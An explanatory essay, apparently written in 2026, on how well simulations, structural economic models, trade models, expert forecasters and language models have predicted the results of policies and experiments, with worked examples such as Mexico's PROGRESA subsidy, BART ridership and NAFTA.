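Simulation may already have reduced the testing needed for a tuberculosis treatment. Tawanda Gumbo, whose company Phase Advance makes such models, told Drug Discovery News in *Are virtual models ready to transform early phase drug development* that his team predicted that the lowest of three doses in a drug combination would cure every patient within four months. A small trial confirmed the prediction, and the drug's maker then tested only that dose in a larger trial, which Gumbo estimates saved $90 million. This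 is Gumbo's own account, but the approach is sensible because the company used the model to narrow the choice of dose and still tested that dose in patients.

All these models depend heavily on earlier human trials. The FLAURA2 team was predicting the effect of a new combination, but it already knew how patients responded to osimertinib and could draw on decades of experience with chemotherapy. Similarly, Gutenkunst and colleagues fitted their cell model to measurements of the whole system before using it to predict the effect of a new intervention. A company with a new target has no such data, and its chance of failure is much higher.

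Both lung cancer forecasts also concerned trials that succeeded. Since 55% of programs pass Phase III, someone who always predicts success will be right more often than not. The simulations would be far more useful to a company if they could identify the other 45% in advance. To show that the simulations can do this, modelers would have to publish every forecast for a series of trials before any results were known.

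## Economic models checked against what happened

Economists have a problem that drug modelers don't, because households and companies respond to what they expect a government to do. A tumor responds to a drug whether or not anyone announced the treatment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment in many rich countries tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. One explanation of the pattern is that employers mistake rising prices for stronger demand for their own products, so they hire more people. But if a government raises inflation on purpose year after year, employers will come to expect it and stop making the mistake. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

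In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, implies that a model fitted to past behavior may fail to predict what policymakers most want to know, the effect of a new policy. The objection applies especially to learned models, and *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) gives it as one reason economists have been slow to use them. But economists can't tell from the critique how much behavior will change, and some old patterns may survive a new policy almost intact.

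### Predicting from goals and constraints

Economists use *structural models* to try to avoid the problem. They describe what people want and what limits their choices, and derive people's behavior from that. If an untried policy would change the limits but not what people want, economists can use the model to predict what people will do under it.

Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain how this could work for a new welfare benefit. Suppose a single mother has $100 a week from other sources and could earn $300 by working, so she is choosing between $100 without a job and $400 with one. The government plans to pay $80 a week to mothers who don't work, which will change her choice to $180 or $400. Some mothers already face that choice, because they have $180 from other sources and could earn $220. If 70% of mothers like her work and 62% of mothers who already face the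 new choice do, the benefit should reduce employment among mothers like her by eight percentage points.

This prediction requires no data on welfare, but it assumes that the two groups of mothers have similar preferences and that nobody is ashamed to take the benefit. Many policies also create choices that nobody faces yet. Most economists therefore write down a formula for people's preferences and estimate its parameters from existing behavior.

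Economists can keep changing a model's formula until it fits the data, and several quite different models may fit equally well. A *holdout test* guards against this by checking the model against data not used to build it. Randomized trials are well suited to this. An economist can fit a model to the control group, predict what the treated group will do, and compare the prediction with the result. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a large error must come from the model. According to Todd and Wolpin, David Wise was the first economist to do this, in 1985, with an experiment on rent subsidies, and few others followed for about twenty years.

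### A Mexican school subsidy

Todd and Wolpin ran one of the best-known of these tests themselves, in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003). In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in ninth grade, and the child had to attend at least 85% of the time. With smaller benefits included, the payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income. The government randomly divided 506 villages into 320 whose families began receiving payments in the fall of 1998 and 186 whose families did not.

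Todd and Wolpin asked whether economists could have predicted the result from data on families who had never received a payment. School was already free, so nobody could observe how families responded to changes in its price. But children in school give up the wages they could have earned, and those wages differed between families.

In the simplest version of the argument, a family values a year of school at α + ε pesos, where α is the average across families and ε varies between them with standard deviation σ. A child who could earn w pesos goes to school if α + ε is greater than w. If ε is normally distributed, the probability of this is 1 − Φ((w − α)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A subsidy of b pesos for attending replaces w with w − b in this formula.

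If α and σ are both 4,000 pesos a year, 31% of the children who could earn 6,000 pesos go to school. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos would raise this to 50%, the same attendance rate as among children who could earn 4,000 pesos without one.

This reasoning treats a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages. Parents may value the two differently, for instance if working children keep part of what they earn. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built another model of PROGRESA that allows the two to have different effects, but they needed data from subsidized families to estimate the difference. Todd and Wolpin also assume that distance from a city affects what a child can earn but not how much parents want the child at home. If parents near cities differ in how much they want their children at home, some of the estimated response to wages could actually come from that difference.

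In the full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. The parents look ahead, but they cannot save or borrow. Families are of three types, with different preferences that the researchers infer from what families do. The researchers chose the formula for preferences partly for how well it fit the data, so testing the model on data they had not used was particularly important.

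They fitted the model to about 3,300 landless families, using data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 but from the program villages only in 1997, before the payments began. Then they predicted what families in the program villages would do in 1998. Nearly all younger children were in school anyway, so the predictions for ages 12 to 15 were the more informative test. The model predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys in that age group would attend school, and the actual figures were 74.4% and 76.3%.

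These figures look excellent, but they are levels of attendance rather than effects of the subsidy. To predict the effect, Todd and Wolpin took three groups of children who had not received the subsidy, predicted how many would attend with it, and subtracted how many actually attended without it. The trial offers more than one way to measure the same effect, and the table gives two of them, in percentage points:

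| Children | Predicted effect | Measured against control villages in 1998 | The same, minus the gap that existed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| Girls aged 12–15 who were behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Boys aged 12–15 who were behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The model predicted the subsidy's effect on girls' attendance fairly well, but for boys it predicted at least twice the measured effect. Predicting no effect for boys would have been about as accurate. The model still predicted boys' attendance with the subsidy accurately, because it added too large an effect to too low a starting point. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted that 68.8% of boys would attend without a subsidy, and 72.5% did.

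However, the measurement could be at fault as well as the model. This part of the trial compared only 262 boys in program villages with 182 in control villages, so the measured effect of 3.8 points has a standard error of about four, even before allowing for similarities among boys in the same village. Chance could easily hide a true effect of ten points. When Todd and two other colleagues analyzed the full sample, which also included families with land, the program helped boys about as much as girls. The small numbers also weaken the evidence that the model succeeded with girls, because the trial could hardly have distinguished an effect of eight points from one of four or fifteen.

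Chen later tried five learned models on the same task. On average, all five predicted attendance rates more accurately than the structural model, and their worst error for any group of children was 6.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. Chen concludes that the Lucas critique mattered very little for this policy. That is a reasonable reading, but it is also based on levels of attendance, which a model can predict accurately while getting the policy's effect wrong. The learned models did much worse when they had to simulate families from marriage onward. Some of their errors reached 30 points, while the structural model's stayed within ten.

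Structural models are attractive mainly because they can compare policies that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin's model predicts that the gain in schooling from Mexico's subsidy would have been about 25% larger, for the same money, if the program had paid nothing before sixth grade and 43% more from then on. It also predicts that an unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would increase schooling only about a fifth as much as the original subsidy, at nine times the cost. A trial of each design would be slow and expensive, so these predictions are useful for choosing which ones to test.

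But the holdout test supports these predictions only indirectly, because it covered one subsidy in one year and the predictions concern children's entire schooling. The model also keeps children's wages fixed. Todd and Wolpin calculate that if a national program kept enough children out of work to raise their wages by 25%, the gain in schooling would shrink by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. A trial in a few hundred villages could also miss this effect.

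### Riders for a railway that had not opened

The economist Daniel McFadden made an earlier prediction of this kind in the 1970s, while the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and assume that more people travel between two zones if the zones are large and close together. These models can describe existing traffic quite well, but they are of little use for predicting travel by a kind of transport the city does not have yet.

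McFadden modeled the choices of individual commuters instead. His method gives each way of traveling a score V, which falls with its cost, its travel time and the walking it requires. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is then

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the options. If driving scores 2, the bus 1 and the train 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Surveys of existing commuters show how much people dislike waiting, walking and paying. A planner who knows the fares and timetable of a new railway can therefore calculate its score before anyone has ridden on it.

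McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the second group again in 1975, after BART had opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's article in ACCESS Magazine (2002) compares his own forecast with what happened:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
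| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

People usually quote only the first row. The other errors range from about one to four percentage points, so the BART forecast's error of a tenth of a point must have been partly luck. McFadden says in ACCESS Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

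The formula may have contributed to the error about buses. In the example above, the train takes 9% of the drivers and 9% of the bus riders. But people who already use public transport are probably more willing than drivers to switch to a train. If so, a model of this type will overestimate how many people keep taking the bus.

Even with some luck, the forecast was a success for theory. The official forecast was more than twice as high as the actual figure, and a city deciding whether to build a railway would benefit greatly from knowing this in advance. The successful forecast also predicted an effect of building BART, at least on BART ridership, because nobody could have ridden BART if it had not existed. The effect on car traffic is less clear, because the 1975 shares do not show how many people would have driven without BART, and the price of gasoline had risen sharply since the first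 survey.

### What happened to trade after NAFTA

McFadden predicted one kind of choice in one region. Economists who study trade agreements try to predict what will happen to every industry in several countries at once, and their predictions have been much less accurate.

Economists usually predict the effects of tariff changes with *applied general equilibrium models*. Such a model contains households, companies and governments in each country. Companies buy from other industries, and the model calculates the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Economists choose its parameters so that it reproduces the figures for a particular year. Then they change the tariffs and recalculate prices and trade.

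Applied general equilibrium models were the main tool for predicting the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico after 1994. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three of the most prominent and concluded that they "drastically underestimated" how much trade between the three countries would grow. They were also poor at predicting which industries would gain most.

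Kehoe's *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* gives figures for one model, by Horacio Sobarzo. They show the percentage change in Mexico's imports from its two partners, relative to the size of the Mexican economy, between 1989 and 2009. The last column comes from a simple rule that Kehoe proposed later. Seven of the 21 industries are enough to show the pattern:

| Industry | Actual change | Sobarzo's model | Kehoe's rule |
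|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | +576% | −12% | +341% |
| Chemicals | +219% | −3% | +116% |
| Nonelectrical machinery | +116% | +21% | +77% |
| Metal products | +95% | +10% | +91% |
| Electrical machinery | +66% | +10% | +53% |
| Wood | +3% | +12% | +66% |
| Petroleum | −71% | −7% | +68% |

Across all 21 industries, with more weight on the larger ones, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual changes was −0.12.

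Kehoe thinks much of the error comes from how these models treat goods that countries barely trade. Suppose Mexicans buy 1% of their scissors from the United States. The model treats this as a weak taste for American scissors, but the reason may be that American companies have not found it worthwhile to set up distribution in Mexico. If removing a tariff makes the scissors 10% cheaper, a typical model might raise their share from 1% to about 1.2%. But an American company may decide that the market is now worth entering, and sales may multiply. Mexico's actual imports of scissors and blades from its partners rose by 175%.

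Of the 1,855 products that Canada sold to Mexico, the 1,326 least traded made up only 10% of the total value, while the six most traded made up another 10%. Kehoe's rule predicts more growth in industries where barely traded products make up a larger share. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual changes, although the rule doesn't explain why companies enter markets, and Kehoe calls it "atheoretical".

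Newer models did not solve the problem. In *Quantitative Trade Models*, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) tested a model widely used by governments on four later trade agreements, such as those between the United States and Chile and between China and New Zealand. For each agreement, they compared predicted and actual exports in each direction, for eight correlations in all. The model's correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero, while the simple rule's averaged 0.49.

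The theory may still be useful for some policies. Kehoe and colleagues note that a model of the same general type had predicted the results of a Spanish tax reform well. A later trade model also predicted the overall growth of trade under NAFTA better than the first ones. According to the Dallas Fed's *NAFTA at 20*, it predicted that trade between the three countries would rise by 25.9% as a share of their total trade, and the actual rise was 24.8%. But economists built that model years after the agreement, when they already knew that the first ones had underestimated the growth in trade.

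A more basic problem is that these tests compare a predicted effect with everything that happened over a decade or two. Kehoe and colleagues had to leave out petroleum, which grew from 2% to 34% of American exports to Chile, mainly because of fracking. They also left out Australian beef, because its price in the United States had soared after an outbreak of mad cow disease. Other industries must have had less obvious shocks.

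Even a perfect model's predictions could correlate weakly with actual changes under these conditions. Suppose an agreement's true effects on different industries have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and unrelated shocks have a standard deviation of 40. The correlation between perfectly predicted effects and actual changes would be only 10/√(10² + 40²), or about 0.24. With 21 industries, chance could easily make the measured correlation slightly negative. The later agreements are somewhat stronger evidence because they provide more correlations to average, but the tariffs they removed had averaged only about 5%, so the true effects may have been small.

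Kehoe's rule has the opposite problem, because its success may have little to do with trade agreements. Barely traded products also tend to grow fastest when an economy is booming and nobody has signed anything. The rule could therefore be good at forecasting trade without showing how much of the growth an agreement caused. (None of this excuses the models for predicting so little growth overall, unless trade would have grown almost as much without NAFTA.)

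### A fairer test of a trade-war model

Some trade economists have responded to the problem of other shocks by giving up on tests. They add enough adjustable parameters to a model that it matches any year's data exactly, so a good match is not evidence that the model is right. Adão and colleagues instead subtract the predicted effects from the observed changes and check whether the remainder is related to the tariffs.

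An invented example with four imported goods shows why this works. Two of the goods face a new 20% tariff. Model A predicts that buyers will pay all of it, so the prices of those two goods will rise by 20%. Model B predicts a rise of only 10%. Both models predict no change in the prices of the other two goods.

| Good | Tariff | Observed price change | Left over after subtracting model A | Left over after subtracting model B |
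|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 20% | +26 | +6 | +16 |
| Lamps | 20% | +12 | −8 | +2 |
| Toys | None | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Shoes | None | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Average for taxed goods minus average for untaxed | | | 0 | +10 |

Model A gets every price wrong, and model B is much closer on lamps. But model A's errors (actual minus predicted) are on average the same for taxed and untaxed goods, as we would expect if they came only from other shocks. Model B's errors average ten points higher for taxed goods, which is how much it underestimates the tariff's effect. The tariff serves here as an *instrument*, meaning something related to the policy's effect but not to the other shocks.

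In a real economy, a tariff on steel can also raise the price of cars, so simply dividing goods into taxed and untaxed is not enough. Adão and colleagues instead weight each tariff, for each price, by how strongly the model predicts the two are connected. They also choose the weights so that the result estimates the error in the model's prediction of the trade war's effect on American welfare. That effect depends on what Americans pay for imports, what they receive for exports and how much revenue the tariffs raise.

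Pablo Fajgelbaum and three colleagues built the trade-war model that passed this test for welfare, and the estimated error in its welfare prediction was small. The test rejected versions of the same model with different values for some important parameters, so the model didn't pass simply because the test was too weak to detect anything.

The model failed for some of the outcomes when Adão and colleagues tested them separately. Its prediction about welfare could still be accurate, because errors can cancel. If a model overstates what Americans lose through import prices by $5 billion and understates what they lose on exports by the same amount, its total will be right. An official deciding whether a trade war is worth its cost could still use that total, but a steel company or a soybean farmer could not rely on the separate predictions. There is also less reason to expect the errors to cancel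 in the next trade war.

An even more important limit is that Fajgelbaum and his colleagues estimated the model's main parameters from the trade war itself. Adão and colleagues allow for this in designing the test, since a model tends to fit the data used to estimate it. The result is good evidence that the model correctly explains what the tariffs did, but weaker evidence that economists could have predicted those effects in 2017, before the tariffs began. PROGRESA was a harder test in this respect, because researchers estimated its model without data from families that received the subsidy.

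### The tariffs of 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on most imports, with much higher rates for many countries. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the tariffs announced that year would raise American consumer prices by about 2.3% in the short run. Prices rose 2.7% in 2025, compared with 2.9% in 2024. Inflation might have fallen further without the tariffs, so the small decline doesn't show that they had no effect on prices.

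Much of the apparent miss arose because the government never fully carried out the policy it had announced. Within days it suspended many of the higher rates and exempted phones and computers. Most goods that met the terms of the existing trade agreement with Canada and Mexico were also exempt. Yale's estimate assumed that the average tariff would rise from about 2.5% to 22.5%, but by the autumn importers were paying only about 11%. If the effect on prices is roughly proportional to the increase in the tariff, the same reasoning gives a price rise of about 1% instead of 2.3%. This part of the miss doesn't count against the theory, because the prediction was for a larger tariff than the government imposed.

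Stockpiling is a weaker excuse. Companies rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, and they could sell those goods for months without raising prices. Imports soared and then collapsed, which is largely why measured American output shrank slightly in the first quarter and grew quickly in the second. But under the Lucas critique, economists should expect people to hurry to act before a new policy begins. A model of the long-run effects can reasonably leave stockpiling out, but a prediction about the next year's prices should include it.

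Other shocks are harder to judge. Oil became cheaper during 2025, which held down inflation, and companies spent heavily on data centers, which supported growth. In April the bank JPMorgan put the chance of a recession at 60%, and there was none that year. Data centers may be part of the reason, but an economist can defend almost any theory by mentioning such a shock only after the recession doesn't happen. The explanation is more convincing if somebody estimates the size of the shock separately, or compares the prices of goods that faced high tariffs with those of similar goods that did not. Even that comparison would leave out any effect the tariffs had on all prices alike, for example by changing the value of the dollar.

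Figures for 2026 are an even worse test of what economists predicted in April 2025. In February the Supreme Court ruled that the law the president had used did not authorize many of the tariffs, and the administration replaced some of them with tariffs under other laws. Testing the original predictions now requires working out which tariffs applied to which goods in each month and rerunning the models with those tariffs.

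## Can experts foresee the results of social experiments?

A missed forecast of a social experiment is harder to explain away than a missed tariff forecast, where an economist can choose afterward which shocks to mention. Researchers describe the trial to outsiders before anyone knows its result, ask them for a numerical prediction and store the answers. The trial's comparison group then controls for most outside shocks.

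Storing forecasts matters because almost any result looks predictable once people have heard it. The economists David McKenzie and Edward Miguel, in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, describe two reactions to trials in poor countries. If a program helped, people say that giving people things obviously makes them better off. If it did little, they say that it obviously couldn't work while other obstacles remained. Both explanations are plausible and were available before the trial, so only a forecast dated before the results shows which one people believed.

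Stored forecasts also include the dull cases that people rarely retell, such as a program expected to raise savings by 4% that raised them by 3%. But they don't cover a random sample of policies, since researchers mostly test programs they hope will work.

### Forecasting how hard people will work

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked experts to forecast an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers did a boring task, pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The experiment's 18 versions differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some versions paid workers more for a higher score, and others tried to motivate them without extra pay, for instance by comparing them with other workers. About 550 people took part in each version, so chance had little effect on the average scores.

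The forecasters, 208 economists and psychologists, learned the results of three versions with different rates of pay, then forecast the average score in each of the other 15. The typical forecast was wrong by 8% of the score. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged all the experts' forecasts for each version, the error fell to 5%, and the correlation between the averages and the actual scores was 0.77. The averaged forecasts were more accurate than those of 96% of the experts.

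Averaging helps because experts make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus an error b that all the experts share and a private error with variance σ². If the private errors are independent, the mean of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If we treat 8% and 5% as root-mean-square errors, the experts' shared error is about 5% and their private errors have a standard deviation of about 6%. The average of five experts' forecasts would then have an error of about 5.7%, so a policymaker who asks five experts gets most of the benefit of asking 208. DellaVigna and Pope also found a large improvement from averaging only five forecasts. However, asking more experts does not reduce the shared error.

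An error of 5% here is a share of the score, so it can be a much larger share of the effect. Suppose workers score 2,000 points with no encouragement and 2,060 after reading a certain message. An expert who forecasts 2,160 is wrong by less than 5% of the score, but has predicted an effect of 160 points when the real one is 60. The correlation is better evidence that the experts knew something about what the different versions would do.

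More distinguished experts did not forecast more accurately. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Experts with more citations did slightly worse than those with fewer, although the experts had expected the most cited people to do best. Experts who had written about the idea behind a particular version forecast it no better than the others. PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics.

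DellaVigna and Pope also asked online workers with little training in economics for forecasts. Their forecasts of the scores were much less accurate than the experts', mainly because they misjudged how high scores would be in general. But they ranked the versions just as well. The typical forecaster's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one, whether the forecaster was an expert, a student or an online worker. The online workers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts', so an official who only needed to choose one of the 15 versions could have relied on the online workers.

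Accuracy on another question did identify good forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope used it, together with signs of effort and confidence, to select the top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group was about 15% more accurate than the academic experts.

### A hundred projects

A single experiment with a simple task might be unusually easy to forecast. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results by the time of the analysis. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part.

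On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the trials found, but the average forecast for each study was still a good guide to which studies would find larger effects. For example, suppose forecasters expect three programs to raise school attendance by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and the actual gains are 4, 9 and 14. The forecasts are more than double the actual gains, but they rank the programs correctly and get their relative sizes roughly right. A ministry that has already decided to fund one of the three could use the forecasts to choose the best, but if it used them to decide whether any program was worth its cost, it could end up funding one that wasn't.

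Overestimates also lead researchers to run trials that are too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. Researchers who expect an effect of 0.2 will therefore recruit about 400 people per group. If the true effect is 0.1, they need 1,600, and their trial has only a 29% chance of detecting it. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before and *shrinking* forecasts, which means moving them toward a more realistic value. Researchers can't make these corrections from theory alone, because they have to compare earlier forecasts with the results of earlier trials.

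Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field again made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. This is worrying for anyone choosing between advisers, because a confident specialist is usually the most persuasive.

Expertise mattered more in another comparison. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and about 6,200 German households to forecast the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists predicted both the average outcomes and the effects far more accurately. Giving the households a realistic number to start from improved their forecasts about as much as a university education did, so part of the economists' advantage may come from knowing how large effects usually are.

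The wider record is mixed. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) covers 104 papers that compare human forecasts with results for more than 3,000 outcomes. When two policies had been tried on the same outcome, the better ways of combining forecasts identified the more effective one more often than chance. But Evans and colleagues describe performance on some tasks as weak to moderate. The measured results also differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed from zero, so researchers often learned something from trials that forecasters as a group had not predicted. This doesn't mean that "no effect" was usually the better prediction, because a precise trial can reject a forecast that is only slightly wrong.

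### Mistakes that forecasters share

In one well-known experiment, researchers handed in "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels and other places, and recorded how many of the people who took them contacted the owner. Evans and colleagues compare the results with what economists had predicted:

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast of the share returned | Actual share returned |
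|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for wallets containing $94 exactly, but they were wrong about the effect of the money. They expected the $94 to lower the return rate by three percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27. Their forecast fits a simple theory of self-interest, in which people are more tempted to keep a wallet when it holds more money. The experimenters suggest that people don't want to see themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet full of cash feels more like stealing. Averaging the economists' forecasts could not have corrected the prediction, because they shared most of the error.

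McKenzie and Miguel give examples from development economics. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested three ways of dividing incentive payments between health workers and their supervisors, and most forecasters were wrong about which would work best. In the Gambia, three programs meant to discourage dangerous migration to Europe had smaller effects than experts predicted. Migration had already fallen, partly because of the pandemic and changes in European asylum law, but local experts still thought it was much higher than it was. When few people are going to migrate anyway, a program can prevent few journeys, so an expert could understand the program well and still overestimate its effect by overestimating how many people would migrate without it.

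Forecasters can also fail to learn from a test when they have its results. In northwestern Pakistan, an automated system phoned voters and played messages recorded by provincial politicians, sometimes with a question for the voter to answer. The calls did not detectably change voters' opinions of the politicians or the government. Before the results came out, the researchers asked 280 academics, students and policy staff to predict them. Nearly all the average forecasts were too high, often more than five times the measured effect, though that ratio exaggerates the error because the effect was close to zero.

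Forecasters stayed too optimistic even after they learned that a pilot with 1,200 households had found no effect. The pilot's results led forecasters who said they knew little about this kind of research to lower their estimates of how many people would answer the politician's question by 16 percentage points, while those who considered themselves familiar with such research hardly changed theirs. The second group may have assumed that the researchers had improved the program since the pilot, which would have been a sensible guess but would also have led them to discount the only direct evidence they had.

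In 2023, the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his collaborators published a larger and often quoted test, but it covered forecasts of social trends rather than experimental results. In two tournaments during the pandemic, the first with 86 teams and the second with 120, social scientists forecast monthly changes in American life satisfaction, political polarization, racial bias and other social measures. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a figure will stay near its past average. In the first tournament, they also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

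In the forecasting tournaments, social scientists predicted trends, not the effects of interventions. The results are therefore good evidence against trusting their predictions of trends, but much weaker evidence about how well they can predict effects. But behavioral scientists have also done badly at predicting effects. In one comparison across several experiments, their predictions were no better, and often worse, than crude rules such as assuming that no intervention works.

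### Theory or experience?

None of these studies shows how the forecasters reached their numbers. Anyone can inspect the equations in a structural model, such as the one for Mexico's school subsidy, but a forecaster who enters "1,900 points" in a survey may have derived that number from a theory of motivation, remembered a similar experiment or guessed.

Several results suggest that academic theory contributed little. Specialists in a topic should know its mechanisms best, but they forecast no better than other academics. Online workers, most of whom had probably never studied economics, ranked the versions of the key-pressing task as well as professors did. Their experience of working for small payments online may not explain this, because academics who had experience with the same website forecast no better for it. The experts also started from three measured results, so they already knew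 how strongly workers respond to pay.

The forecasters may have used some informal theory. Everyone has some idea of why people try harder, and a crowd may predict well because these ideas are roughly correct. But if nobody can write out the steps, the forecast is closer to a hunch than to mechanistic reasoning, and its success is weak evidence about whether a prediction derived from an explicit theory would succeed.

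A more direct test is to give the same forecaster the same experiment twice, once with an explanation of the mechanism and once without. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with a language model forecasting the results of 40 artificial machine-learning tasks in which a simple program learns to sort data into classes. The intervention gave the program the squares of its inputs, which let it learn curved patterns as well as straight ones. Its effect depends almost entirely on whether the pattern in the data is curved. It raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points in the tasks with curved patterns and lowered it by about one point in the others.

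The forecaster always received a description of the task. In some cases it also received a note about the pattern, which was either true or false:

| Information given to the forecaster | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Description and a true note | 3.80 |
| Description only | 6.39 |
| Description and a false note | 8.15 |

Without a note, the forecaster did little more than predict a gain midway between the two outcomes. If half the tasks gain 11.4 points and half lose 1.1, someone who always predicts a gain of five points will have an average error of about 6.25. The true note reduced the error by 41%, so knowing the right mechanism can help a lot, but believing the wrong one led to worse forecasts than having none.

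These figures also allow a rough estimate of how reliable a theory has to be. If a note is true with probability p, the expected error is 3.80p + 8.15(1 − p). This is lower than 6.39 when p is greater than about 0.4, so in these tasks notes would improve forecasts on average even if almost 60% of them were false. The threshold would be different in other tasks. It also accounts only for average forecast error, whereas a doctor who acts on a false note may do harm that several true notes cannot make up for.

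The tasks favored theory because one fact determined nearly everything, and the researchers who wrote the notes knew that fact. Ning and colleagues got a less encouraging result when language models wrote the explanations. In 72 tests, a model had to predict how changing a program would affect its accuracy at recognizing toxic chemicals, measured from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with one, and 0.0202 with an explanation from a nearly identical case. These differences are too small to matter.

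The explanations did make the forecasts more consistent. When the model forecast the same case twice, its answers differed by 64% less with an explanation than without one. But accuracy barely improved, so a reasoner who keeps reaching the same answer may feel that it is better supported than it is. When the researchers repeated the test with a second model, the explanations again made its answers more consistent, but its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

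This experiment used a language model and computer programs, so it cannot show how much economists or doctors gain from explanations. A true account of the mechanism greatly improved predictions, but a plausible account produced in the ordinary way did not reliably improve them. Arguments about theory often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of account.

### Forecasts by language models

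Researchers now also use language models to forecast experiments on people. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the survey answers of many different Americans, first with one version of the materials and then with another. The difference between the simulated answers was the predicted effect. Across 70 survey experiments, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and equaled or beat those of human forecasters. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Commenting on it, the economist Steve Bickley warned that a system can predict people's responses without understanding people.

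A language model that imitates people's answers well can still be wrong about the effects of an experiment. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine percentage points, compared with about four for the regressions.

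The models erred partly because they exaggerated the connection between what people believe and what they do. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in the simulated data. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made one group's simulated answers most realistic, the errors in the simulated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had more success with three foreign-policy experiments, where simulated participants responded in the same direction as people did. The sizes of the effects were less reliable, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test.

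A model's training data may also include the results it is supposed to predict. Hewitt and colleagues addressed this by checking unpublished studies, and accuracy remained high. Vivalt (2026) took more precautions in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* The models used preregistered plans, had no internet access, and forecast only results that became public after their training data ended. Vivalt also searched for earlier talks and abstracts that might have revealed the findings, and checked that the models still beat simple rules without the papers they had forecast best.

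The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a test where students' scores have a standard deviation of 100. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. The model's forecasts did not systematically overestimate effects by a wide margin, as human forecasts often do, and the effects fell inside its stated ranges about as often as they should have.

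Small errors are easier to achieve when most effects are small, so a fairer measure is how much the model improves on always predicting zero. After subtracting the error due to chance in the trials, the model's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting zero, a reduction of 62%. The typical remaining error was about 0.12 standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, a program with a predicted effect of 0.1 would have about a 20% chance of doing nothing or causing harm. For a predicted effect of 0.3, the chance would be under 1%, though that figure is too low because a few papers had very large errors.

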